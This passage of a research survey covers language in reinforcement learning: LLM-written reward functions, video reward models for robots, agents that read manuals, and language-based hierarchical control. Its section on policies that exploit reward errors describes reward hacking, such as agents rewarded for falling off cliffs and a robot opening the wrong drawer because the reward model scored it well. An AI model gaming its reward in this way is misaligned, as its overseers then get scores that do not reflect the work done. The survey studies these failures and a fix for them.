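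Yu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to expand a request into a detailed description of the movement, then to write code that set the reward's targets and weights. A planner searched for actions with a high reward and replanned as the robot moved, so the method did not train a policy. The method reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand, compared with 50% for a version in which GPT-4 chose from a fixed set of skills.

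Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 more freedom and used its rewards for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy with each function and measures how well the policy does the task. GPT-4 then receives the best function and a record of how the value of each part changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. A run has five such rounds. In one example, GPT-4 made a reward for rotating an object more sensitive to small errors and capped another part of the reward function.

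Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. Removing its feedback on the separate parts of the reward lowered the average score by 28.6% on one of the two groups of tasks. Eureka automates the search for a reward that is easy to learn from, but a person must first define the task in code by supplying the measure of success that Eureka uses to pick the best reward function in each round.

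Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, removed that requirement. In their method, language models write both the reward functions and the measures used to choose between them, based only on a written description of the system and its goal. The results were as good as Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so finding a good one took repeated runs. Because both jobs rely on the same description, a misunderstanding of the task could affect both the reward and the measure meant to catch its faults.

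### Reward models for robots

Reward code needs measurements such as the position of a cup, which a robot in a real kitchen may not have. Newer reward models instead score video of the robot against an instruction. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a robot was asked to put a toy giraffe in a bowl. It placed the giraffe next to the bowl before training with such a model and inside the bowl afterwards. *SOLE-R1* (2026) aims to train robots with a video-language model as the only source of reward, without demonstrations or tuning for the task.

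The scores can be badly wrong, though. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had failed to pull out a drawer and only 2 to one that had succeeded.

Scores can also change with the wording of the instruction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wrote an average of nine equivalent instructions for each of 2,390 recordings of real robots. In one case, a model gave the same recording a score of 1 or 5 depending on whether the instruction was "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" or "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

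The table shows how often the same recording received a passing score under one wording and a failing score under another. In the second column, the new wording described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse.

| Model | Synonyms | Action and result swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 16.4% |
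| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 11.4% |

These rates are higher than the chance that any single rewording changes the verdict, which was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 in the second column. The general models tested are no longer the newest, but larger models were not reliably more consistent. RoboReward-8B, trained specifically to score robot videos, did better than most of them despite its small size. It may have benefited from familiar material, since the recordings came from a benchmark created alongside it.

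### Policies that exploit the errors

A reward model's mistakes matter more during training than its average accuracy suggests, because the policy learns to do whatever scores well. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) describes agents in Montezuma's Revenge that earned reward for falling off cliffs. When the researchers altered a perfect reward, adding small rewards in the wrong places (false positives) hurt the agents more than removing some of the correct ones (false negatives). In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM supplied the reward for a simulated robot learning to assemble a nut. The reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

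That failure is easy to spot from the robot's success rate. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that the success rate does not reveal. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it with Robometer, a recent reward model. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the robot also opened the upper drawer and failed the task more often, an increase of 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion increased successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

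The cause lies in what the policy does before training. Most failed attempts achieve very little and score low, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores high. The training method penalises large departures from the original policy, and in theory it gives each outcome a new probability proportional to:

old probability × exp(reward / β)

A smaller β allows bigger changes. Suppose a robot starts with 20% successes, 10% wrong-drawer failures and 70% other failures, and the exponential term is 4, 3 and 1 respectively. Multiplying each percentage by its term gives 80, 30 and 70, and dividing by their total of 180 gives the new percentages. Successes rise to 44%, but wrong-drawer failures also rise, to 17%, even though they score lower than successes. Both rise because the other failures, which score lowest, fall to 39%.

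This also explains why Robometer had seemed accurate. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, which is barely better than chance. The problem was hard to see in the overall figure because easy failures were far more numerous. RoboReward-8B was consistent across different wordings but still led to the same increase in wrong-drawer failures.

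The problem also occurred on a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of attempts before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion. Luo and colleagues also used their explanation to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of cubes would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted and did not increase in the other two.

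They fix this by scoring a second version of each video, in which every object that the instruction doesn't mention is back where it started. The upper drawer is already partly open at the start, so if the robot pulls it further, the second version shows it in its original position and there is no progress to reward. Training with this reward raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The fix requires redrawing the scene, which is easy in the simulator used for training but harder with video from a real kitchen.

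### From a sentence to a policy without a task reward

Another way to avoid a faulty reward model is to turn the sentence into a demonstration. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, did this in three steps:

1. Imagine. A video model generates a short clip of the behaviour that the sentence describes.
2. Project. The generated frames may show things that the agent's body cannot do, so the system replaces each one with the most similar image from the agent's own past experience.
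3. Imitate. A pre-trained model supplies a policy that visits similar states.

The third step needs no further training because the model has already learned many behaviours from recordings without rewards. It represents each state by a list of features φ(s), and for any vector z it has a policy π_z that does well under the reward φ(s) · z. To imitate a clip, the system sets z to the average of φ(s) over the matched frames. The resulting policy favours states that share the features of the clip.

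Sikchi and colleagues tried 25 instructions, such as "cartwheel" and "walk using three legs", on simulated bodies, with five attempts each. GPT-4o compared videos of each attempt with those of a basic policy trained on image-and-text similarity. RLZero won 83.2% of the comparisons, while the strongest alternative, GenRL, won 76.8%, a difference of 8 wins out of 125. RLZero produced a policy in about 25 seconds, whereas GenRL needed three to five hours of training for each instruction. RLZero could also skip the first step and imitate YouTube videos of people.

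Errors now arise in the video or the matching rather than in the reward. The small video model failed to produce a proper clip for "kick", and the matching sometimes focused on the background or confused a simulated walker's head with its legs. These mistakes are visible in the frames, unlike a bad score from a reward model, so a person can check for them before the agent moves.

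## Can an agent transfer to a new environment by reading about it?

Language can give a robot a goal, as in the instruction "put the red cup on the shelf", or describe how the kitchen works, as in the note "the left end of the shelf is loose". The robot can use the note whatever its task is. In a Markov decision process, the note gives information about the transition function T, while other descriptions give information about the reward function R.

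*Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2017) argues that descriptions of an environment are better suited to transfer than instructions. The instruction "Move towards the wooden door" only helps in a game that has a wooden door to reach. But an agent that has learned what "red bat that moves horizontally" means in one game can work out how "a tan car moving slowly to the left" will behave in another, even if the two games have completely different goals.

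Descriptions are harder to act on than instructions because they don't name an action, so the right response also depends on the agent's goal. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I put the bowls away". A robot that is cleaning up should move on to the next job, but one that is serving dinner should go and get the bowls.

### A manual for Civilization II

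*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) gave an agent the official manual of Civilization II, a strategy game about building cities and conquering territory. The manual's 2,083 sentences mix rules, help with the controls, and advice such as building cities on grassland or plains with a river.

The agent chooses its moves by Monte Carlo search. On every turn it plays 500 simulated games from the current position, each 20 steps long, and picks the move with the best average result. A typical player has about 10²¹ combinations of moves to choose from, so the agent also learns a value function Q(s,a), which estimates how good action a is in state s and steers the simulations towards promising moves. The manual affects the value function in three steps:

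1. Find a relevant sentence. For each possible action, the network gives every sentence y a probability proportional to exp(u · φ(y,s,a)). The features φ pair properties of the sentence with properties of the game, for example the word "river" with a river on the map. Training adjusts the weights u.
2. Label the words. The network marks each word of the chosen sentence as describing an action, describing a state or being background, based partly on the sentence's grammar.
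3. Score the action. The value is Q(s,a) = w · f(s,a,y,z), where z stands for the labels. One feature in f equals 1 if the action is to irrigate and the sentence contains "irrigate" as an action word.

Suppose a group of settlers can either irrigate or build a city, and the chosen sentence recommends irrigation. If the simulated games go better after irrigating, training raises the weight that links the word to the action. Nobody labels the sentences or the words. Simulating whole games would take too long, so each simulation stops early, and the only training signal is the ratio of the agent's game score to its opponent's at that point.

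Branavan and colleagues counted how often different versions of the agent beat the game's built-in opponent within 100 steps.

| Version of the agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| Linear value function, no text | 17.3% |
| Neural network, no text | 26.1% |
| Full network, manual with its words scrambled | 40.3% |
| Relevant sentences, but no word labels | 46.7% |
| Full network, real manual | 53.7% |

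In full-length games, the complete agent won 65.4%, compared with 31.5% for the best version without text.

The scrambled manual is the most informative control. It contains the same words as the real one in random positions, and the network is the same size. The agent given this manual still had a win rate 14 percentage points higher than the network without text, so about half of the complete agent's advantage didn't require real sentences. The larger network may account for that half, or the agent may have made some use of isolated words such as "river". The other 13 points came from the arrangement of words into sentences, which is good evidence that the agent used some of the sentences' content.

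The manual helped mainly at the start of the game. An agent that could use it for only the first 50 steps won 53.3% of its games, almost the same as with the manual throughout. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of newspaper sentences, the agent chose sentences from the manual 94.2% of the time in the first 25 steps, but only 71.8% over the whole 100 steps. They point out that the manual is written for first-time players and is of little use later in the game.

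These results concern playing one game better, not transfer to another. Every test started from the same position, and the agent learned its value function from scratch on every turn.

### From one game to another

Narasimhan and colleagues tested transfer directly. They asked people to watch videos of simple two-dimensional games and describe the creatures and objects in them. They trained an agent on one set of games and then moved it to another set, where it received new descriptions and continued to learn from reward.

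The agent represents each entity by two joined vectors, [v_o ; v_z]. v_o belongs to the entity's symbol and starts out random if the entity is new. The agent computes v_z from the entity's description. A scorpion in a new game therefore has a meaningless v_o at first, but if its description resembles that of a dangerous spider in an old game, its v_z already carries useful information.

The network then approximates a planning method called value iteration:

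Q(s,a,Z) = Σ T(s′|s,a,Z) [R(s′,Z) + γV(s′,Z)]

Here Z is the set of descriptions, s′ is a possible next state and V(s′,Z) is the value of the best action from there. The sum is over all possible next states. Because T and R depend on Z, changing a description changes the agent's predictions about the world and therefore the best action. The researchers checked this by placing an unfamiliar entity near a trained agent. Before the agent had any contact with the entity, the estimated value of the entity's square rose if the description presented the entity as a friend and fell if it presented the entity as an enemy.

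The table shows average rewards in the new games. The agents in the last two columns use the same kind of planning network, so the difference between their rewards is due to the text.

| New game | Stage of learning | Standard network, no transfer | Transfer without text | Transfer with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends & Enemies 2 | First 50,000 steps | −0.24 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| | After learning | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
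| Freeway | First 50,000 steps | −0.95 | −0.32 | −0.01 |
| | After learning | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Boulderchase | First 50,000 steps | 2.88 | 3.77 | 5.37 |
| | After learning | 10.67 | 12.22 | 12.08 |

The descriptions improved the agent's initial performance in all three games but made almost no difference to its final performance. They helped less without the planning component. In Boulderchase, a standard network with text started slightly worse than one without text (3.44 against 3.77).

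The experiment also made reading easier than usual because each description was attached to its entity, so the agent never had to work out which entity a sentence was about.

### Games that require reading

*RTFM* ("Read to Fight Monsters"; Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) reshuffled the facts in every game so that an agent couldn't learn, for example, that goblins are always dangerous and avoid them without reading. In one game, the agent must defeat the Order of the Forest, and a document explains that goblins belong to that team and that "fanatical" weapons beat fire monsters. The agent has to pick up the fanatical sword and attack the fire goblin, while ignoring another weapon and another monster. In the next game, goblins may belong to a different team and fanatical weapons may beat something else. The test games use assignments that never occurred in training.

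The researchers' network, txt2π, extends FiLM, in which a sentence adjusts the image features. In txt2π, the image features also adjust the representation of the text, so what is on the grid can influence which parts of the document matter. In the simplest version of the game, txt2π won 83% of unseen games. FiLM won 49%, which is about what an agent can win by picking up a weapon at random and attacking the right monster.

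The full version has moving monsters, several monsters to a team and more natural sentences. In this version, txt2π won 55% of unseen games on a small grid and 43% on a larger one, while people could win consistently. txt2π also needed to practise on easier versions first. On the small grid, it won 65% of its training games after gradual practice, but only 23% when it started on the full version.

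RTFM still gives the agent some help in connecting words to objects, because the square with the goblin contains the word "goblin". *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) removes this help in a game called Messenger. The agent sees only symbols and must learn from reward which symbol people call a "mage" or a "wizard". It must collect a message from one entity and deliver it to another, the goal, while avoiding enemies. It earns 0.5 for collecting the message and 1 for delivering it, and loses 1 if it touches an enemy or reaches the goal without the message.

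Suppose the screen shows ▲, ● and ■, and the manual reads:

- The wizard is holding the secret papers.
- The hound is waiting for them.
- The aircraft is deadly.

Suppose an agent has learned that ▲ is the wizard, ● the dog and ■ the plane. In one game, it goes to ▲ and then ●, earning a reward of 1.5. The next game looks the same on screen, but now the plane has the papers and the wizard is deadly, so going to ▲ gives a reward of −1 and ends the game. Only the text distinguishes the two games, so no agent can reliably win both without reading it.

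The agent can learn which name belongs to which symbol by combining the manual with its rewards. If the wizard has the papers, according to the manual, and the agent receives a reward of 0.5 for touching ▲, then ▲ must be the wizard. Some entities always appear together during training, so the agent can't tell them apart just by counting which words occur alongside which symbols.

Hanjie and colleagues' network, EMMA, uses attention to match symbols with sentences. If ▲ has matching scores of 3, 1 and 0 for the three sentences, softmax turns these into weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. EMMA then replaces ▲ on the grid with the weighted average of the sentences' vectors. This average roughly encodes that the entity has the message, so the rest of the network can treat every message holder alike, whatever its symbol.

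The entities stand still in the first of Messenger's three stages and can move in the second. The third adds enemies that look identical to the message holder and the goal. The manual might describe an approaching wizard with the papers and a fleeing wizard who is deadly. If the agent stands in column 2 while one wizard (▲) moves from column 6 to column 5 and another moves from column 8 to column 9, the first is approaching, so it has the papers. The agent has to compare several frames to tell them apart.

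EMMA won 85% of unseen games in stages 1 and 2, but only 10% in stage 3. When the researchers gave the network the correct pairing of sentences and entities, it won 80% in stage 3, so the main obstacle was matching sentences to movements. This was also a problem in training, where EMMA won only 22% of its stage 3 games. It still won 75% of stage 2 games with unfamiliar synonyms, but when training and test manuals included negated sentences such as "the mage is not the message", it won 59%, with large differences between runs.

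Other networks memorised the training games. In stage 2, for example, txt2π won 94% of the games it had trained on but 0.3% of the unseen ones.

### Familiar colours with new effects

*Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues) found overfitting in a simpler setting. Its platform, BabyAI++, adds coloured floor tiles to the BabyAI grid world. Some tiles are traps, some are sticky and some reverse the agent's steering, and a text explains what each colour does in the current game. Training includes every colour and every effect but leaves out some pairings. For example, an agent might meet blue traps and green sticky tiles in training, but no green traps. The paper reports a "huge performance drop" for existing methods on unseen pairings.

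*BabyAI++* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports success rates for a level in which the agent has to reach a red ball. An agent that used FiLM to combine the text with the image succeeded in 98.6% of the training games and 85.5% of the test games. An agent with no descriptions scored 95.8% in training and did better than the FiLM agent on the test games, at 93.7%. The researchers suspect that the FiLM agent had memorised whole sentences instead of learning what the words meant. A third agent, which used attention to match sentences to tiles, fell from 97.5% to 94.2%. The test games included familiar pairings as well as new ones, so the drops on new pairings alone were probably larger.

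The success rate did not drop noticeably on a harder level, where the agent had to put one object next to another. The agent with attention succeeded in 68.3% of test games, compared with 52.1% for the agent without descriptions. Text can therefore help in new conditions, but the benefit depends heavily on how the network connects sentences to its observations.

### Learning language by predicting what happens next

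Most of these agents learned what words mean from reward, which may arrive only once or twice in a game. Lin and colleagues instead trained an agent called Dynalang to use language to predict the future. It learns a world model, a network that predicts the observation and reward that will follow each action.

At every step, the model takes in one image and one word or piece of a word, and compresses them into a representation z_t. Before seeing them, it has already made a prediction, ẑ_t, based on its previous representation, its memory and the last action. Training reduces the prediction loss:

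L_pred = 0.5 × max(1, KL[z_t ‖ ẑ_t])

The KL divergence measures how far the predicted distribution ẑ_t is from the actual distribution z_t, and is 0 when they match. The maximum makes training ignore divergences smaller than 1. Other losses train z_t to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, the word and the reward.

Suppose the agent reads "the bottle is in the living room" and sees the bottle there a minute later. The sentence makes that image easier to predict, so the agent's world model learns to connect the two even if the bottle earns no reward. Instructions work the same way, since "get the bottle" helps the model predict that picking up the bottle will be rewarded. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on sequences that the world model generates. Because the model also predicts words, it can train on ordinary text before the agent starts acting.

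In a simulated home, Dynalang used varied hints well, while ordinary language-conditioned policies got worse as the language became more varied. Dynalang also learned the training games in Messenger's hardest stage. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Dynalang with showing that grounding can emerge from prediction, without separate training to link words to things.

This grounding did not carry over to new games, however. Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, tested Dynalang on unseen Messenger games and found that it won almost none of them. They suspect that it needs an explicit way to match sentences to entities. Their own system, LED-WM, adds attention similar to EMMA's to the world model that Dynalang was built on. It also measures how each entity moves relative to the agent:

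D = (direction from agent to entity) · (direction of the entity's last move)

Both directions are vectors of length 1. In the example with two wizards, the ▲ that moved from column 6 to column 5 is to the agent's right and moved left, so D = −1. The ▲ that moved from column 8 to column 9 moved away from the agent, so D = 1. The attention mechanism can therefore use D to distinguish approaching entities from fleeing ones without inferring this from the images.

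The policy learns inside the world model and then acts directly. Earlier systems that combined language with a world model and could play unseen games either searched through possible futures before each move, which is slow, or needed expert demonstrations. Nguyen and Lee also compared LED-WM with CRL, an earlier method meant to stop agents learning fixed associations such as "a dog is always the goal".

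| Player | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynalang | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| EMMA, trained in stages | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| CRL | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 52% | 35% |
| Expert humans | 98% | 98% | 84% |

EMMA's result in stage 2 relied on practising stage 1 first. Without that practice it won 45%.

LED-WM did poorly in stage 2 because it had trained on only one combination of movements. Every training game has one entity that chases the agent, one that flees and one that stands still, but a test game might have three that chase. LED-WM could handle new wording and new roles, and it won 96.6% of test games that kept the training combination.

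More varied training seems to help. In a related set of games where training included several combinations of movements, LED-WM averaged 1.16 out of 1.5 on the hardest test. The best version of EMMA-LWM, an earlier world model that needs expert demonstrations, scored 0.62.

Nguyen and Lee also tried training the policy in the world model's simulation of a new game before it played the game itself. In stage 3 this raised the average score from −0.11 to −0.01, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

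All of these Messenger results come from 10 × 10 grids of symbols, where the system has access to every entity's exact position. Nguyen and Lee's example of a useful description is a warning to a cargo robot that the floor is slippery, so anything it pushes will slide faster than usual. LED-WM's measure of movement was built for entities that chase, flee or stand still, and would be of little use to that robot.

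## How does language link high-level and low-level control?

Clearing a table takes a household robot hundreds of small movements. If the only reward comes when every cup and plate is on the shelf, a robot that starts by moving at random may never earn it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work between two policies. A high-level policy, π_h(g|s), chooses a subgoal g based on the state s, such as getting the red cup onto the shelf. A low-level policy, π_l(a|s,g), chooses the actions to achieve it. After a number of steps, the high-level policy chooses the next subgoal based on the new state.

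Dividing control between a high-level policy that chooses subgoals and a low-level policy that carries them out makes the search for a reward much shorter. Suppose a robot has 40 possible actions. It can take five actions in a row in 40⁵, or about 100 million, ways, and most of them achieve nothing. If a trained low-level policy can turn each of 80 subgoals into five useful actions, the high-level policy has only 80 options to try.

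The designer has to decide what form the subgoals take.

| Form of the subgoal | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made skill | A grasping routine | Someone has to build every skill |
| Learned code | "Option 3", whose meaning emerges in training | Training often settles on useless codes |
| Goal state | Exact positions for all the objects | It includes details that don't matter, and is hard to use with camera images |
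| Sentence | "Put the red cup on the shelf" | The low-level policy has to learn what the words refer to |

### Named subtasks

An early step towards instructing agents in sentences was to give them only the names of subtasks. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) gave an agent a sketch of each task, which lists its subtasks by name. In their crafting game, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both start with "get wood" and then have a step at a crafting station. The agent isn't told what the names mean, and it is rewarded only for finishing the whole task.

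Each name has its own small network, or subpolicy. The agent follows the first subpolicy in the sketch until that subpolicy chooses a special STOP action, then moves on to the second. Both tasks use the same "get wood" subpolicy, so training pushes it towards behaviour that helps with both, which is fetching wood. Training begins with short sketches because an untrained agent almost never completes a task with four or five subtasks.

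The table shows how often different agents completed tasks in the crafting game. The agents did not train on the two new tasks, which had four subtasks each.

| Agent | Practised tasks | New tasks, with a sketch | New tasks, without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network that receives the whole sketch | 49% | 1% | – |
| A separate network for each task | 44% | – | 1% |
| Option-critic, which learns its own codes | 47% | – | 42% |
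| A subpolicy for each name | 89% | 77% | 76% |

The agents in the first and last rows had the same sketches, so the sketches alone don't explain the difference. The gain came from giving each subtask its own network, since the agent could reuse these networks in a new order. Without a sketch, the agent found a working order by trial and error.

The method used subtask names only as labels, so replacing "get wood" with "subtask 7" would have changed nothing. This also limits the method, because nothing connects the names "get wood" and "get iron", and an agent that has learned the first has no head start on the second.

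### Searching through sentences

The same three researchers next used full sentences, in *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017). In the paper's reinforcement learning task, an agent searches for treasure on a map. The treasure always lies in the same position relative to some landmark, for example just left of a heart, but the map changes and the agent doesn't know which landmark matters. It has to walk to a square and dig, which ends the episode whether or not the treasure is there.

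The agent first learns to follow written descriptions of the treasure's location by imitating an expert on 250 tasks. A new task comes without a description, so the system makes up its own:

1. A second network, trained on the earlier descriptions, generates 100 candidate sentences.
2. The agent follows each sentence for about ten episodes.
3. The system keeps the sentence that earned the most reward and trains the agent further on the new task.

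Agents usually explore by adding randomness to their actions or weights, which produces mostly aimless behaviour. An agent that follows a random sentence from this network at least walks to a plausible place and digs there. On 50 new tasks, as soon as the agent had chosen a sentence, it outscored a version that represented each task by a learned vector. Further training widened its lead.

This comparison changes both how the task is represented and how the agent searches. A separate test, in which models had to infer a rule for editing text from five examples, gives better evidence about the effect of the sentences themselves. A model that wrote down a rule and then applied it got 76% of new strings right, compared with 62% for a model without language and 59% for one that learned to write descriptions only as an extra exercise. In this test, language helped only when the model used its written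 rule to produce the answer.

### Instructions as high-level actions

One sentence can describe where a treasure lies, but clearing a table takes a series of instructions. Jiang and colleagues built an agent whose high-level policy issues a new instruction every few steps. Their simulated environment contains five coloured balls, and the agent can push any ball in one of eight directions, which gives the 40 actions in the example above. The instructions specify where objects should be relative to each other, such as the red ball to the left of the blue one.

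They trained the low-level policy first. Its reward depends on Ψ(s,g), the test of whether state s satisfies instruction g. If s′ is the state after the action, the reward is:

- 1 if Ψ(s′,g) = 1 and Ψ(s,g) = 0
- 0 in all other cases

The agent therefore earns a reward only if its own push made the instruction true. A program called the language supervisor, which has access to the exact position of every ball, computes Ψ. It can also list the statements that are true of a scene.

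An untrained agent rarely satisfies the instruction it was given, but its pushes often satisfy some other instruction by accident. Hindsight instruction relabelling uses these accidents. Suppose the instruction is "red left of blue" and the agent makes three pushes:

| Step | Push | Reward for "red left of blue" | Statement that has just become true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green ball to the left | 0 | None |
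| 2 | Green ball to the left again | 0 | "Green left of purple" |
| 3 | Red ball forwards | 0 | "Red in front of cyan" |

Without relabelling, this episode contains no reward. Relabelling stores step 2 a second time, as if the instruction had been "green left of purple", with a reward of 1. It does the same for step 3 with "red in front of cyan".

Step 1 also helped, since it moved the green ball part of the way. For each step, the algorithm picks four later steps at which an instruction became satisfied and stores the earlier step with those instructions too. It multiplies the reward by γ = 0.9 for each step of delay, so step 1 gets a reward of 0.9 for "green left of purple" and 0.81 for "red in front of cyan". These values only roughly estimate how useful the push was, but they were good enough for training. Relabelling is possible because the low-level policy learns by Q-learning, which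 can use stored experience from an episode with a different goal.

### What the words contribute

Jiang and colleagues counted how many instructions the low-level policy completed in an episode of 100 steps, and compared sentences with several alternatives.

The first was a one-hot code, which gives every instruction its own number, so the codes for "red left of blue" and "red left of green" have nothing in common. With 600 instructions, this code worked as well as sentences or better. The researchers then increased the number of inputs without adding any new goals. They used paraphrases and synonyms to produce more than 10,000 sentences, and gave the one-hot agent up to 20 unrelated numbers for each instruction, or 12,000 in total. The one-hot agent got much worse, whereas the agent with sentences learned even faster than before. Sentences therefore had no advantage over numbers for a short,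 fixed list of instructions, but they helped when the agent had to handle many ways of asking for the same thing.

Another network compressed each sentence into a vector from which it could recover every word, but the vector's parts don't correspond to words in any obvious way. The agent completed about 6 instructions per episode with these vectors, compared with about 21 with sentences. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the compositional structure of language is critical. However, the vectors were computed in advance, while the sentence encoder was trained together with the policy, and this difference may explain some of the gap.

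An agent using a bag-of-words representation, which ignores word order, improved quickly at first but levelled off at about 8 instructions per episode. An agent with full sentences but no relabelling also did much worse.

The hardest test concerned the word "red". In training, "red" never appeared in the first half of an instruction, though it could appear in the second half. Every test instruction had "red" in the first half. The researchers also ran an easier test, with a random 70% of the instructions for training and the rest for testing. They measured the generalisation gap as a proportion:

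gap = 1 − (test score / training score)

This is about 0.60 (1 − 8.13/20.09) for sentences in the "red" test and about 0.90 (1 − 0.76/7.54) for the compressed code.

| Test | Input | Training instructions completed | Test instructions completed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Sentences | 21.50 | 21.49 | 0.00 |
| Random split | Compressed code | 6.26 | 5.78 | 0.08 |
| "Red" split | Sentences | 20.09 | 8.13 | 0.60 |
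| "Red" split | Compressed code | 7.54 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

When "red" moved to a new position, the agent with sentences kept 40% of its performance and the agent with the compressed code kept 10%. An agent acting at random completed 0.18 test instructions, so the compressed code was of little use there. Sentences clearly helped the agent apply a familiar word in a new place, but an agent that had fully learned "red" would have lost almost none of its performance, and both agents came close to that on the random split.

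### Choosing from a menu

After training the low-level policy, Jiang and colleagues trained the high-level policy to use it. The high-level policy picks an instruction, and the low-level policy acts on it for five steps before the next pick. The high-level policy chooses from 80 instructions, or 240 in an environment with cubes and cylinders as well as balls. The reward improves only when the whole arrangement is right. In one task, this requires ten relations between the balls to hold at once.

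Jiang and colleagues' complete agent solved all three standard tasks. An agent without a hierarchy solved two when given the exact positions of the balls, and none when working from images. Two earlier hierarchical methods, option-critic and HIRO, solved none even with exact positions. HIRO's high-level policy outputs a goal state. Neither method had the language supervisor, which gave Jiang and colleagues' low-level policy extensive feedback on what it had achieved. The results therefore show that the whole system works, but not how much of its advantage came from expressing goals in language.

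The high-level policy itself gains nothing from the structure of language. It outputs one value for each of the 80 items on the menu, and would work just as well if the items were only numbered. In an additional experiment, the researchers replaced the menu with a network that generates sentences. The agent did about as well, but the network tended to produce only some of the possible sentences.

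A real kitchen has no language supervisor, so Jiang and colleagues suggest using image-captioning and question-answering models instead, though these would sometimes make mistakes. The instructions were also tailored to the tasks. Sentences about the relative positions of two objects are well suited to arranging balls, but they wouldn't help a robot open a jar.

### Instructions from human players

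People can supply a much wider range of instructions than a program can. *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) collected instructions from pairs of people playing a strategy game against a computer. One player wrote orders but couldn't move units. The other controlled the units, and their job was to follow the orders rather than to win. In 5,392 games, the players produced about 76,000 instructions, including "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south".

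The researchers trained one network to imitate the instructor and another to imitate the executor. They then played the pair against an agent that imitated the human actions without any instructions.

| How the executor represents instructions | Games won |
|---|---|
| No instructions | 41.2% |
| One-hot code | 49.6% |
| Bag of words | 54.2% |
| Recurrent network, which keeps the word order | 57.9% |

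The 41.2% figure represents an even match because many games ended in a draw. Instructions added as much as 16.7 percentage points, of which the one-hot code alone accounted for 8.4. About half of the benefit therefore came from separating planning from execution, without using the words in the instructions. Individual words added another 4.6 points, and word order added 3.7.

Encoding the words of an instruction also helped more when the instructor had more instructions to choose from. When the menu grew from 50 instructions to 500, the instructor's win rate fell from 44.6% to 43.1% with a one-hot code but rose from 47.8% to 57.9% with a recurrent network. With the larger menu, an instructor that models sentences word by word won 54.8% of games, slightly fewer than one that compares complete instructions.

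The instructor sometimes ordered an attack with units it didn't have, and the executor sometimes acted without any order. Both networks learned only by imitation, so training did not penalise instructions that achieved nothing. Reinforcement learning could provide that feedback, and Hu and colleagues recommend it as the next step.

### Phrases for small movements

Robots have a related problem with task labels. "Pick coke can" and "pour cup" have no words in common, even though the arm does much the same thing in both tasks until it is holding the object. Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, added a layer of short phrases between the task and the action, such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right". If o is the camera image, g the task, z the phrase and a the action, the policy is:

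π(a,z|o,g) = π_h(z|o,g) · π_l(a|o,g,z)

A single vision-language model first predicts a phrase, such as "move arm left", and then predicts the action with that phrase as an extra input. Because the model also receives the image and the task when predicting the action, the same phrase can mean a precise movement to above a bowl in one task and a small adjustment to a jar lid in another.

A program generates the phrases from the robot's recorded movement, ignoring the small components and naming the others in order of size. It produced more than 2,500 phrases from 100,000 demonstrations. The researchers avoided human labels because people often misjudged the direction of a movement or when it changed.

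On eight difficult kitchen tasks with ten attempts each, RT-H succeeded 40% of the time and RT-2, the same kind of model without the phrases, 25%. That is a difference of 12 successes out of 80. Two further versions replaced the phrases with numbers:

- One gave each phrase its own number. It did much worse than RT-H.
- The other ignored the phrases and used an algorithm to sort similar actions into numbered clusters. It did only slightly worse than RT-H on average, and better on the two hardest tasks, opening and closing a pistachio jar.

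Belkhale and colleagues take the first result as evidence that the structure of language matters. A plausible reason is that "move arm forward" and "move arm forward and close gripper" share words, while their numbers share nothing. But the clusters, which also had no words, came close to RT-H, so a well-chosen code can provide much of the same benefit. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 105 papers on language in robots and other embodied agents and warned against crediting language with the success of a whole system. Controls like the numbers and the clusters are needed to separate the effect of the words from that of the extra layer.

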